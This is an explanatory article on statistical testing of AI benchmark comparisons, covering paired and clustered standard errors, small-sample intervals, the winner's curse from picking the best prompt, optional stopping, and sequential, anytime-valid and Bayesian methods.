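# Adaptive selection and misleading significance claims in AI benchmark comparisons

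## How benchmark differences are tested

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside researchers publish the percentage each model gets right, and readers compare those percentages to judge which model is better at, for example, programming or refusing dangerous requests. A gap between two percentages can be due to luck, because a benchmark contains only some of the questions its builders could have asked and a language model may answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. Statistical tests estimate how large a gap luck alone would produce. The usual tests assume that evaluators chose the questions, the set-up of each model and the amount of testing before they saw any scores. If earlier scores influence those choices, which is called adaptive selection, a test can produce a statistically significant result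 that the evidence does not support.

A typical release announcement claims that model A outperforms model B because A scores 72% on a 500-question benchmark and B scores 70%. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a similar gap on 615 business questions, where Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 88.4% (95% confidence interval 87.1–89.7%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scores 87.2% (85.8–88.7%). Overlap between confidence intervals is a poor test of whether two models differ, though many readers would call this result a tie because the intervals overlap.

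### From a gap to a p-value

An item is one question or task together with its scoring rule. A configuration is everything that evaluators fix about a system when they score it: model version, prompt, tools, decoding settings (such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word) and, for an agent, the code around the model. If a configuration earns $s_i = 1$ for a right answer on item $i$ and 0 for a wrong one, its accuracy on $n$ items is the mean

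$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i .$$

Hardly anyone cares about these 500 items in themselves, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats them as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. The quantity a reported score should estimate, called the estimand, is the configuration's accuracy over that whole population.

Now imagine repeating the evaluation many times, each time with 500 fresh items. The scores would scatter around the estimand. Their spread of values is the sampling distribution, and its standard deviation is the standard error. For right-or-wrong items the estimate is

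$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n},$$

which gives about 2.0 percentage points for both A and B. Had the two models answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2}$, or 2.9 points.

But they answered the same questions, and the paired analysis uses that. It takes the difference $d_i = s_{A,i} - s_{B,i}$ on each item and computes

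$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}(d_i - \bar{d})^2}.$$

Suppose model A alone solves 55 items, model B alone solves 45, and both succeed or both fail on the other 400. The paired standard error is then 2.0 points. This is smaller than the unpaired standard error because the models tend to fail the same items, and the effect of that shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

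The z-score is the difference divided by its standard error, here 2.0/2.0 = 1.0. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two models had equal accuracy over the population. For z = 1.0 it is 0.32. The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here −1.9 to +5.9 points. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when p is below 0.05, which is equivalent to z exceeding 1.96 in either direction or the 95% interval excluding zero. The two-point lead is not significant, because with this much disagreement between the models, A would need a lead of almost four points.

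Coverage is how often a procedure's intervals contain the true value over repeated evaluations. A procedure for 95% intervals should have 95% coverage, but a single interval cannot show whether it does.

For the business benchmark, the widths of the published intervals imply a standard error of roughly 0.7 points for each score. An unpaired test of the 1.2-point gap then gives z of about 1.2 and p of about 0.23. A paired test might give a different result, since the paired difference can be significant even when the two intervals overlap, but it requires the item-by-item scores.

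The same calculation can be rearranged to find how many items a benchmark needs to support a claim. By Miller's formula, detecting a true difference $\delta$ with 80% probability at the 5% level requires about $(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \mathrm{Var}(d)/\delta^2$ independent items. With the disagreement assumed above, a true two-point gap requires about 3,900 items.

### Why a bell curve describes a column of ones and zeros

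The multiplier 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, and a list of right and wrong answers looks nothing like a normal distribution. The central limit theorem supplies the connection. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, state it this way: if $X_1, \dots, X_N$ are independent draws from one distribution with mean $\mu$ and finite variance $\sigma^2$, and $\hat{\mu}$ is their average, then

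$$\sqrt{N}(\hat{\mu} - \mu) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2) \quad \text{as } N \to \infty .$$

Intuitively, a plot of how often each total score occurs is bell-shaped because far more arrangements of right and wrong answers produce a score near the middle than an extreme one. One item out of 500 can move the score by at most 0.2 points, so an extreme score requires a great many items to fall the same way independently. The bell shape appears whatever the individual scores look like.

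The argument depends on decisions made before the data are collected. Items have to be chosen for the benchmark without regard to how these models did on them, or the scores are no longer independent draws from the population of interest. Evaluators have to choose each configuration without consulting its scores on these items, because a configuration that scored best on them did so partly by luck. And nobody can choose $n$ while watching the running total.

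### Clusters and repeated answers

Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, recommended, among other things, printing the standard error and the number of items beside each score, and analysing paired differences wherever two models are tested on the same items. Much of the later work on error bars for language models starts from these recommendations. When Miller wrote, model reports mostly printed the highest score in bold without showing whether it was distinguishable from the next one, though the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 gave simple intervals on a number of benchmarks.

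Some benchmarks ask many questions about one passage of text, or translate one problem into many languages. A model that misreads the passage will miss several questions at once, so the items are not independent. The clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations from the mean within each cluster before squaring them:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i-\bar{s})\Big)^2},$$

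where $c$ runs over clusters and $i$ over the items within one. When the items in a cluster succeed or fail together, their deviations pile up instead of cancelling, and the squared sum grows. If all the items in a cluster always shared one result, each cluster would count as a single observation. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points where the naive formula gave 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which poses grade-school mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. For a paired comparison the same correction applies to the differences $d_i$.

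The other large ingredient is repetition. Write $x_i$ for the model's average score on item $i$ over endless attempts and $\sigma_i^2$ for the variance of a single attempt. If the model answers every item $K$ times, the variance of the benchmark score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right).$$

More attempts per item shrink only the second term. In Miller's worked example, where item difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two attempts cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Treating all $K \times n$ answers as independent gives the wrong standard error, because answers to the same item are clustered. Lowering the temperature to make answers repeatable is no substitute for more attempts, because it changes the system under test.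 In one of Miller's true-or-false examples, it also triples the variance between items.

Wang (2025) measured these two terms across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Wang calls the variance from drawing particular questions data noise and the variance from generating particular answers prediction noise; the total variance is their sum. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the data component of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction component. Generating several answers per question therefore helps more in a paired comparison than single-model results suggest. Wang also compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, using the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One prediction per task gave a paired z-score of 1.7.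 Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

Wang also found that the total noise is predictable enough for a rule of thumb. With one answer per item, the paired standard error of a difference is close to the standard error of one model's score. At 72% on 500 items, that is 2.0 points, so the 55-to-45 split in the example above is about what we would expect from two real models. All the evidence comes from benchmarks that score correctness, and the rule has not been tested on other kinds of scores.

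Some benchmark papers obtain their error bars by rerunning the same items, which captures prediction noise but misses data noise. Even so, scores can vary widely between reruns. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one configuration on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The textbook formula gives only 4.7 points for that benchmark, even though it includes noise from the choice of tasks. Part of the excess may be chance, since 23 runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but the grading is also random, because a language model writes new criteria for every task on every run and then applies them.

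Adding benchmark items does not reduce the error introduced by grading and prompting. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows by simulation that confidence intervals that ignore the choice of prompt and judge get worse coverage as the benchmark grows, because the intervals narrow while the omitted variance stays the same. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) examines LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. It shows algebraically that when particular judges favour particular systems, the resulting error variance shrinks with more judges but not with more items. In Anand's 350,000 judgments, this variance was comparable in size to the real differences between systems when judges scored answers one at a time on a generic scale. It almost disappeared when judges picked the better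 of two answers, although the system shown first then won 8.6 percentage points more often. Whether an interval should include such variance depends on the estimand, so a claim about "the model" must account for prompt choice, while a claim about one named configuration need not.

### When a benchmark is simply small

The central limit theorem applies to large samples, and many current benchmarks are not large. Bowyer and colleagues point to AIME with 15 competition problems, MLE-bench with 75 machine-learning contests, and FrontierMath, whose roughly 300 problems fall into 23 categories, some with fewer than three. To test the standard interval at such sizes, they simulated evaluations with known true accuracies. They drew 100 accuracies, generated 200 datasets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 items,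 the standard 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower for smaller datasets.

The standard interval fails most visibly when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A model that solves 20 items out of 20 has an estimated standard error of zero, so its standard interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, designed for proportions in 1927, runs from about 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts from every accuracy being equally likely gives nearly the same range. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one. In their simulations, bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed items, did about as badly as the standard formula. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, likewise warns against the bootstrap below 100 items and prefers intervals on paired differences. Accurate coverage is harder to achieve with clustered data. In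 small samples, even intervals based on the clustered standard error had less than their nominal coverage, and of the methods Bowyer and colleagues tried, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached it.

Even on a large benchmark, a paired test can have a small effective sample, because only the items on which the two models differ provide information about which is better. Suppose two closely related models differ on only 26 of 500 items, and A wins 18 of those to B's 8, again a two-point lead. The normal approximation gives p = 0.049, which counts as significant, but the exact sign test, which computes how often a fair coin would split 26 tosses at least that unevenly, gives p = 0.076.

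No choices in these simulations depended on scores, so the error comes from the approximation, and more items or a better formula will remove it. Adaptive selection causes a separate error. If a developer tries twenty prompts and reports the highest score, that score overstates the prompt's true score on average (statisticians call this the winner's curse). Measured in standard errors, the overstatement is as large on 50,000 items as on 500. A Wilson interval around the reported score doesn't correct for this, because it assumes the prompt was chosen without looking at the scores.

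### How often anyone reports an interval

Historically, few benchmark papers have reported intervals of any kind. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of those papers, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *FlyAOC* (2026) notes that the papers behind several well-known agent benchmarks, SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld, give point estimates without formal intervals or tests. One reason is cost, since a single agent task can involve a long and expensive chain of actions.

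A more recent audit found better reporting, though in a different population of papers. Anand sampled 320 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found 227 that compared systems using an LLM judge. Estimates of the share reporting any uncertainty range from 46% to 67%, and about one paper in five states whether the evaluation was run more than once. Anand also collected the improvements these papers claim, including 53 differences in win rate with a median of 7.0 points. Of these, 37 were smaller than the smallest difference Anand's own set-up could detect with one judge. That set-up used different items and judges from the papers, so the count is only indicative, but it suggests that typical claimed improvements are about the size of the noise.

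Developers' reports on their own models are even patchier. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three of them on a virology test that all three included. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gives labelled confidence intervals, but Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's on o3 do not. The newest audit, Türkoğlu's *The novelty exposed* (2026), covers 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. Only 8 reran the competing models under a single set-up, and 4 reported more than one training run. When a report copies a competing model's score from elsewhere, the two models' set-ups may differ in ways that no paired test can correct. Türkoğlu did not count how many reports gave confidence intervals for benchmark scores.

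Readers often cannot tell what configuration produced a score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathers 213 published results for OpenAI's GPT-5 and finds that 202 omit the temperature or the limit on output length. Three organisations report MATH-500 scores for the same model that range from 84.7% to 98.9%, a spread many times larger than sampling error on 500 problems would produce.

### When scores steer the evaluation

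None of these surveys recorded how many prompts the researchers tried, which items they discarded or why they stopped when they did. A standard error does not include that information either. A choice is adaptive whenever it depends on scores already seen, and scores can influence choices at three points.

Scores can determine the items, the configuration, and when testing stops, and one evaluation can involve all three. A benchmark builder may remove questions that an existing model already answers correctly, or a testing program may pick each new question based on the answers so far. A developer may try many prompts or model variants and publish the best, or an agent may rewrite its own code and keep the versions that score higher. An evaluator may also keep adding items until one model is clearly ahead, so that the number of items, $n$, depends on the scores.

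The effect on the sampling distribution also takes three forms, alone or together. The distribution's centre can shift, so that the average reported score differs from the estimand. Keeping the best prompt shifts the score upward, and keeping the items that a particular model failed shifts that model's score downward. If the shift is fixed, adding items makes the result more misleading in one respect, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

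Selection can also change the spread of the reported score. If the winning prompt differs from one repetition to the next, this adds variance that the usual formula leaves out. Selection can also reduce the spread. The higher of two independent scores from equally good configurations has a standard deviation about 17% smaller than that of either score alone, so the printed error bar would be too wide as well as off-centre.

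The distribution can also lose its normal shape. For example, an evaluator might run 100 items and continue to 500 only if the early score looks promising. Over many repetitions, the reported scores mix a broad group from the short tests with a narrow group from the long tests. The broad group lies mostly on the low side, so the mixture is skewed. Even if the mean and standard deviation are known exactly, the range within 1.96 standard errors of the mean need not contain 95% of the scores.

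## Picking the best and stopping when ahead, 1940s to 1960s

Decades before language model benchmarks existed, statisticians had worked out what happens when researchers report the best of several options or stop when the result looks good. In both cases the reported number is a maximum of random quantities, taken over options in the first and over time in the second.

### The highest of several scores

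Suppose a developer writes ten prompts for one model and scores each on a 500-item benchmark. All ten have a true accuracy of 75%, so each score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25/500}$, or 1.94 percentage points. The developer publishes the highest score.

Measure each score's error in standard errors and treat it as a standard normal variable $Z_i$. If the errors are independent, the largest of them, $M_k$, lies below $x$ only when all $k$ of them do, so

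$$P(M_k \le x) = \Phi(x)^k ,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a single error lies below $x$. The density is $k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}$, with $\varphi$ the normal density, and numerical integration gives the mean and standard deviation. For two scores they are 0.56 and 0.83, for ten 1.54 and 0.59, and for a hundred 2.51 and 0.43. The winner's curse therefore makes the best of ten prompts read 1.54 × 1.94 = 3.0 points too high on average.

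The overstatement grows slowly with the number of attempts. For any $t > 0$,

$$e^{t\,\mathrm{E}[M_k]} \le \mathrm{E}[e^{tM_k}] \le \sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{E}[e^{tZ_i}] = k\,e^{t^2/2},$$

and taking logarithms with $t = \sqrt{2\ln k}$ gives $\mathrm{E}[M_k] \le \sqrt{2 \ln k}$, whatever the correlation between the errors. Going from ten independent prompts to a hundred adds only another 1.9 points.

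The winning prompt's error can never exceed the largest of the ten errors, and it reaches that worst case when all ten prompts have the same true accuracy. If one prompt is truly ten points better than the rest, it wins almost every time, so selection barely inflates its score.

Independence is a poor assumption when all the prompts face the same items, because an easy draw of items raises every score at once. A simple model gives every pair of errors the same correlation $\rho$ by building each one from a common part $C$ and a private part $E_i$, all independent standard normals:

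$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,C + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,E_i .$$

The common part cannot affect which prompt wins. The mean of the maximum is therefore $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times its value for independent errors, and the variance of the maximum is $\rho + (1-\rho)v_k$, where $v_k$ is the variance for independent errors. At $\rho = 0.7$ the average overstatement falls from 3.0 points to 1.6, while the standard deviation of the published score rises from 1.1 points to 1.7. Wang's rule of thumb, that a paired standard error is about as large as the standard error of one score, implies a correlation near 0.5 between the errors of two different models. The correlation is probably higher between prompts for a single model, but a developer would have to estimate it from the item-by-item scores.

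The distribution of a maximum is also skewed, with a longer tail on the high side, but the skew has very little effect on how often the usual interval contains the truth. The usual 95% interval around the best of ten independent scores contains the truth with probability of about $0.975^{10}$, or 78%, and when it misses, it almost always lies wholly above the true 75%. A bell curve with the correct centre and spread gives the range $1.54 \pm 1.96 \times 0.59$, which contains the maximum 95.1% of the time, with 3.5% above the range and 1.4% below. Nearly all the lost coverage therefore comes from the shifted centre. At a correlation of 0.7, where the shift is smaller, the uncorrected interval covers the truth about 89% of the time. Real developers cannot correct the shift by subtracting 3.0 points, because their prompts differ in quality by an unknown amount and the subtraction would usually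 be too large.

Selection also raises the false-positive rate of a significance test. Suppose the developer wants to beat a fixed target of 75% and runs a one-sided 5% test on each prompt, which requires a score of 78.2%. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false success is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. Course slides on clinical trials from the University of Washington (2024) tabulate the same calculation as a reason to name one primary outcome in advance; five tests give 23%. At a correlation of 0.7, the chance for ten tests is about 18.5%. To bring the chance back to 5% for ten independent tests, the developer must run each at the 0.51% level, which raises the required score to 80.0%.

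### Several variants against one baseline

More often the developer compares new prompts with an old one, whose score is just as noisy, rather than with a fixed target. Dunnett (1955), in *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control*, solved this problem for agronomists and pharmacologists. If the control happens to score low, every treatment looks good, so the comparisons are not independent, as an earlier method had assumed they were.

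Let $\bar{X}_0$ be the control's mean and $\bar{X}_1, \dots, \bar{X}_p$ the treatments' means, each from $N$ independent observations with variance $\sigma^2$. Two differences $\bar{X}_i - \bar{X}_0$ and $\bar{X}_j - \bar{X}_0$ share only the control's error, so their covariance is $\sigma^2/N$. Each has variance $2\sigma^2/N$, and the correlation is one half. Dunnett then looked for the multiplier $d$ that satisfies

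$$P(T_1 < d, \dots, T_p < d) = 0.95,$$

where $T_i$ is the error in the $i$-th difference divided by its estimated standard error. In large samples $d$ is 1.64 for one treatment and 2.42 for nine. For two-sided limits the figures are 1.96 and 2.75.

Dunnett's multipliers also apply to a benchmark comparison of a baseline and nine variants on the same items, provided that all pairs of scores correlate about equally and the developer uses the paired standard error. Shared item difficulty cancels, as in any paired comparison, and the variants' differences from the baseline still correlate at one half. At $\rho = 0.7$ the paired standard error is $1.94 \times \sqrt{0.6}$, or 1.5 points. A single variant chosen in advance must then lead the baseline by 2.5 points to count as a significant improvement, while the best of nine must lead by 3.6. If all nine variants were only as good as the baseline,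 a developer who used the 2.5-point threshold would find at least one false improvement about 23% of the time.

Dunnett's limits hold jointly for all the comparisons, so they also hold for whichever one the researcher picks after seeing the results. One of the paper's examples compares three chemical treatments of fabric with the standard process. The strongest treated fabric broke at 61 pounds on average, against 50 for the standard, and the joint lower limit on the improvement was 2 pounds. The lower limit would have been about 4 pounds if this had been the only comparison planned.

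This protection requires more data. To keep an 80% chance of correctly picking out the one superior treatment, nine treatments need about 1.9 times as many observations each as a single treatment. Dunnett also showed that the control should get roughly $\sqrt{p}$ times as many observations as each treatment, or three times as many when there are nine. On a fixed benchmark, this would mean extra runs of the baseline, which reduce only the noise from generating answers. The multiplier also depends on $p$, so a developer who tried forty prompts but reports only nine will have used the wrong multiplier.

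### Testing until one side is ahead

Until the 1940s nearly all statistical theory took the sample size as fixed in advance. Abraham Wald's sequential analysis, developed for munitions testing and kept secret during the Second World War, made the stopping point depend on the data. On a paired benchmark, his sequential probability ratio test uses only the items on which two models disagree. The null hypothesis is that each model wins half of these items, and the alternative is that model A wins 60% of them. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under the alternative divided by their probability under the null, starts at 1. Each win for A multiplies it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each win for B multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

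Testing stops in A's favour when the ratio reaches an upper limit and in favour of the null when it falls to a lower one. Any sequence of results that ends at or above an upper limit $U$ is at least $U$ times as probable under the alternative as under the null. Summing over all such sequences gives $1-\beta \ge U\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate and $\beta$ is the chance of missing a real 60% advantage. Wald therefore set $U = (1-\beta)/\alpha$ and, by a symmetric argument, set the lower limit at $\beta/(1-\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\beta = 20\%$, the limits are 16 and 0.21. By Wald's approximations, the test uses on average about 95 disagreements if A's advantage is real and 66 if there is none, compared with 153 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. The 55-to-45 split in the earlier example would leave the ratio at 0.99, so testing would continue.

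Trouble starts when someone stops early but uses a test designed for a fixed size. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, imagined an unscrupulous experimenter who wants a statistician to reject a true null hypothesis. The observations are standard normal with sum $S_n$, and the statistician rejects when $S_n > a\sqrt{n}$. With $a = 3.09$ the false-positive rate at any fixed $n$ is one in a thousand. The experimenter simply continues until the inequality holds. Success is certain, by a theorem that Erdős (1942), in *On the Law of the Iterated Logarithm*, credited to Khintchine and Kolmogorov:

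$$\limsup_{n\to\infty} \frac{S_n}{\sqrt{2n\ln\ln n}} = 1 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

Since $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ grows without limit, $S_n/\sqrt{n}$ eventually passes any threshold. Robbins added that no dishonesty is needed, because the experimenter and the statistician are often the same person.

The theorem is less alarming in practice than it looks, because $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ reaches 1.96 at around 900 observations but 3.09 only at around $10^{51}$. Chance crossings come much sooner than that, but the theorem does not give their frequency. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Beverley Rowe calculated the rates in 1969. For normal data and a nominal 5% two-sided test at every look, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14% after five equally spaced looks. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reproduces their figures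 of 19% for ten looks, 25% for twenty and 37% for a hundred. Even two looks give 8.3%, according to an earlier set of the University of Washington (2023) slides.

These rates are lower than those for independent tests because later looks include the earlier data. Five independent tests would give 23%. The z-scores at $n_1$ and $n_2$ observations have a correlation of $\sqrt{n_1/n_2}$, which is 0.71 for a half-way look and the final one. The rate rises even less when each result is only a win or a loss, partly because the first five pairs cannot produce a significant result. Testing after every pair then gives a false positive rate of 5.5% at ten pairs and 23% at a hundred.

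Stopping when ahead distorts the average reported score much less than picking the best does. Suppose two equally good models are compared with a paired standard error of 2.0 points at 500 items, and the developer stops at 250 items if model A leads significantly. The developer stops early in 2.5% of repetitions, with an average lead of 6.6 points. Over all repetitions, early stopping raises A's average reported lead by less than 0.1 points. Its main harm is a higher false-positive rate, unless the developer publishes only the evaluations that stopped early.

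If researchers plan in advance when to look at accumulating data, a stricter significance threshold at each look can keep the overall false-positive rate at its intended level. Ludbrook gives a threshold of 1.6% per look for five looks. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports that McPherson found ten looks need 1.07% each and stressed that a trial's protocol should fix the number and timing of looks beforehand. People who check a benchmark score as results come in seldom have such a schedule.

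### Intervals that hold at every look

Anytime-valid methods do without the schedule. Their error rates hold whenever the analyst decides to stop, for whatever reason. They rest on an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, which is easiest to follow as a statement about gambling. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money, never goes into debt, and makes a series of bets that would be fair if the null hypothesis were true. Let $W_t$ be the gambler's wealth after $t$ items. Suppose the gambler quits on first reaching $1/\alpha$. No quitting rule of this kind can turn fair bets into an expected profit, so expected final wealth is at most 1. But wealth is at least $1/\alpha$ whenever the gambler reaches the goal, so the probability of reaching it cannot exceed $\alpha$:

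$$P(\text{there is a } t \text{ with } W_t \ge 1/\alpha) \le \alpha .$$

Wald's likelihood ratio can be read as a gambler's wealth. Under the null hypothesis, each item multiplies it by 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, so the bet is fair because the average multiplier is $\tfrac12 \times 1.2 + \tfrac12 \times 0.8 = 1$. An evaluator can therefore check the ratio after every item and declare A better as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false positive. An e-value is any non-negative statistic whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1, such as the gambler's wealth on quitting. *Safe Testing* (2019) develops a general theory of tests based on e-values. The reciprocal of an e-value serves as a p-value, so an e-value of 20 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

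Inverting such tests gives confidence sequences. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Donald Darling and Robbins introduced the idea in 1967. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) extended it to data that need not follow a particular distribution.

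One of their bounds can be derived in a few lines. Let $S$ be the sum of the errors so far and $v$ the sum of their variances. For normal errors and any fixed number $\lambda$, the quantity $\exp(\lambda S - \lambda^2 v/2)$ is a fair gambler's wealth. A single $\lambda$ is a bet on one size of effect and does badly at others, so the gambler divides the initial stake over many values of $\lambda$, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/r$. The combined wealth is

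$$W = \sqrt{\frac{r}{v+r}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{S^2}{2(v+r)}\right).$$

By Ville's inequality this stays below $1/\alpha$ forever with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Solving for $S$ gives

$$|S| < \sqrt{(v+r)\,\ln\frac{v+r}{\alpha^2 r}} ,$$

and dividing the right-hand side by the number of items gives the half-width of the interval. The constant $r$ sets the sample size at which the interval is tightest relative to the ordinary one. At that point the half-width is 3.04 standard errors instead of 1.96.

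The table applies the formula, with $r$ tuned for 500 items, to the earlier paired comparison, where the difference on one item has a variance of 0.2.

| Items | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.8 points | ±15.0 points | 1.71 |
| 500 | ±3.9 points | ±6.1 points | 1.55 |
| 2,000 | ±2.0 points | ±3.1 points | 1.60 |
| 5,000 | ±1.2 points | ±2.1 points | 1.66 |

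With a width ratio of 1.55, an evaluator needs about 2.4 times as many items to reach the same precision. But the interval stays valid even if the evaluator stops at 180 items because the lead looks convincing, or continues past 500 because it does not.

Better mathematics can reduce this extra width but cannot remove it. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that the law of the iterated logarithm prevents any confidence sequence from shrinking faster than $\sqrt{\ln\ln n/n}$, and that making a bound tighter at large sample sizes makes it looser at small ones. Howard and colleagues found a confidence sequence that stays within twice the width of an ordinary confidence interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

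The table assumes the variance is known. Estimating it from the data gives an asymptotic confidence sequence, which *Confidence Horizons* (2026) presents as the time-uniform counterpart of intervals based on the central limit theorem. Like those intervals, it is approximate and can fail in small samples. An exact guarantee based only on each difference lying between −1 and 1 would widen the interval at 500 items to ±13.6 points. Methods that estimate the variance while keeping the guarantee undo much of this widening. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (Kuchibhotla and Zheng, 2021) uses a sharper inequality for bounded data. In its experiments, this roughly halved the samples needed to estimate a mean or find the best of several options.

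None of this protects against choosing the best of several variants. A developer who runs ten confidence sequences and publishes the most favourable reintroduces the winner's curse, and must divide $\alpha$ by ten or make a similar correction. E-values make one such correction easy, because the average of ten e-values is itself an e-value, however strongly the prompts' errors correlate. An average of 20 is therefore evidence at the 5% level that at least one prompt beats the baseline, though it does not identify which one. Researchers have since adapted these tools to language-model evaluation and to agents that test their own revisions.

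### The Bayesian reply

Some statisticians think these adjustments are unnecessary. According to the likelihood principle, the evidence in a dataset depends only on how probable the data are under each hypothesis, so the experimenter's reasons for stopping are irrelevant. In a remark quoted in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018), Leonard Savage recalled hearing this from George Barnard in 1952 and thinking it scandalously wrong, though he later found it hard to believe that anyone resisted it.

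The proof is short. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, consider a stopping rule that depends only on the data. Once the data $x$ are given, the rule either stops there or does not, and it does so with the same probability under both hypotheses. That probability cancels from Bayes' theorem:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid x, \text{stopped})}{P(H_0 \mid x, \text{stopped})} = \frac{P(x \mid H_1)}{P(x \mid H_0)} \cdot \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)} .$$

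The first factor on the right is the Bayes factor. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) concludes that an experimenter who must report the Bayes factor cannot fool anyone by secretly stopping early.

How much protection this gives depends on the prior. With a flat prior on the true lead, the 95% posterior interval has the same endpoints as the ordinary confidence interval, so Robbins's experimenter can still wait until it excludes zero, even if the models are exactly tied. A Bayesian can answer that a flat prior gives an exact tie zero probability. If true leads were distributed as the prior describes, 95% of the posterior intervals would contain the true lead, whatever the stopping rule. But that rate is an average over possible leads, and the intervals can miss much more often at a particular one, such as a tie.

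A prior that gives an exact tie positive probability does better. Suppose the null hypothesis is an exact tie, and under the alternative true leads vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The Bayes factor then equals the wealth $W$ used for the table. A result that just reaches p = 0.05 at 500 items gives a Bayes factor of only 1.8, and reaching 20 takes a z-score of 3.04. Hendriksen and colleagues show that under a null hypothesis that completely specifies the data's distribution, the chance that a Bayes factor ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Here a Bayesian and someone using e-values would stop at the same time.

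The agreement is weaker for null hypotheses with unknown parameters. The error rate then generally holds only on average over the prior for those parameters. Hendriksen and colleagues prove that it holds for every parameter value in some important cases, including a Bayesian t-test with a suitable prior and stopping rule. Some popular default priors depend on the planned sample size, and these lose the immunity to stopping rules entirely. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) adds that a stopping rule matters even to a Bayesian if it carries information about the quantity of interest beyond that in the data.

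The same reply applies to picking the best of ten prompts, and the protection again comes from the prior. If true accuracies scatter around 75% with a standard deviation equal to the standard error, and the prior reflects that, a winning score of 78.0% shrinks to an estimate of 76.5%. A flat prior leaves the estimate at 78.0%, still subject to the winner's curse. Readers could judge roughly how much to shrink the winning score from the spread of the ten scores, but only if they can see all ten.

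## Reusing one test set, 2014 to 2026

Machine learning researchers usually score a model on a test set, use the result to build the next model, and score that one on the same items. In the earlier examples, by contrast, all ten prompts existed before anyone scored them. From 2014 onward, theorists showed that reusing a test set this way can inflate scores far more than picking the best of a fixed list. Other researchers then measured the inflation with new test sets and found much less than the theory allowed.

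### Why later questions depend on earlier answers

Statisticians already knew a two-step version of the problem as Freedman's paradox, after David Freedman's 1983 simulation. An analyst runs a regression with many candidate predictors, drops those that look unpromising, and reruns it on the same data with the rest. In Freedman's simulation no predictor was related to the outcome, yet the second regression showed significant relationships. Suppose the first step keeps every predictor with p below 0.25. If the predictors are uncorrelated, their p-values hardly change in the second regression, so an unrelated predictor that was kept has about a 20% chance (0.05/0.25) of passing a 5% test.

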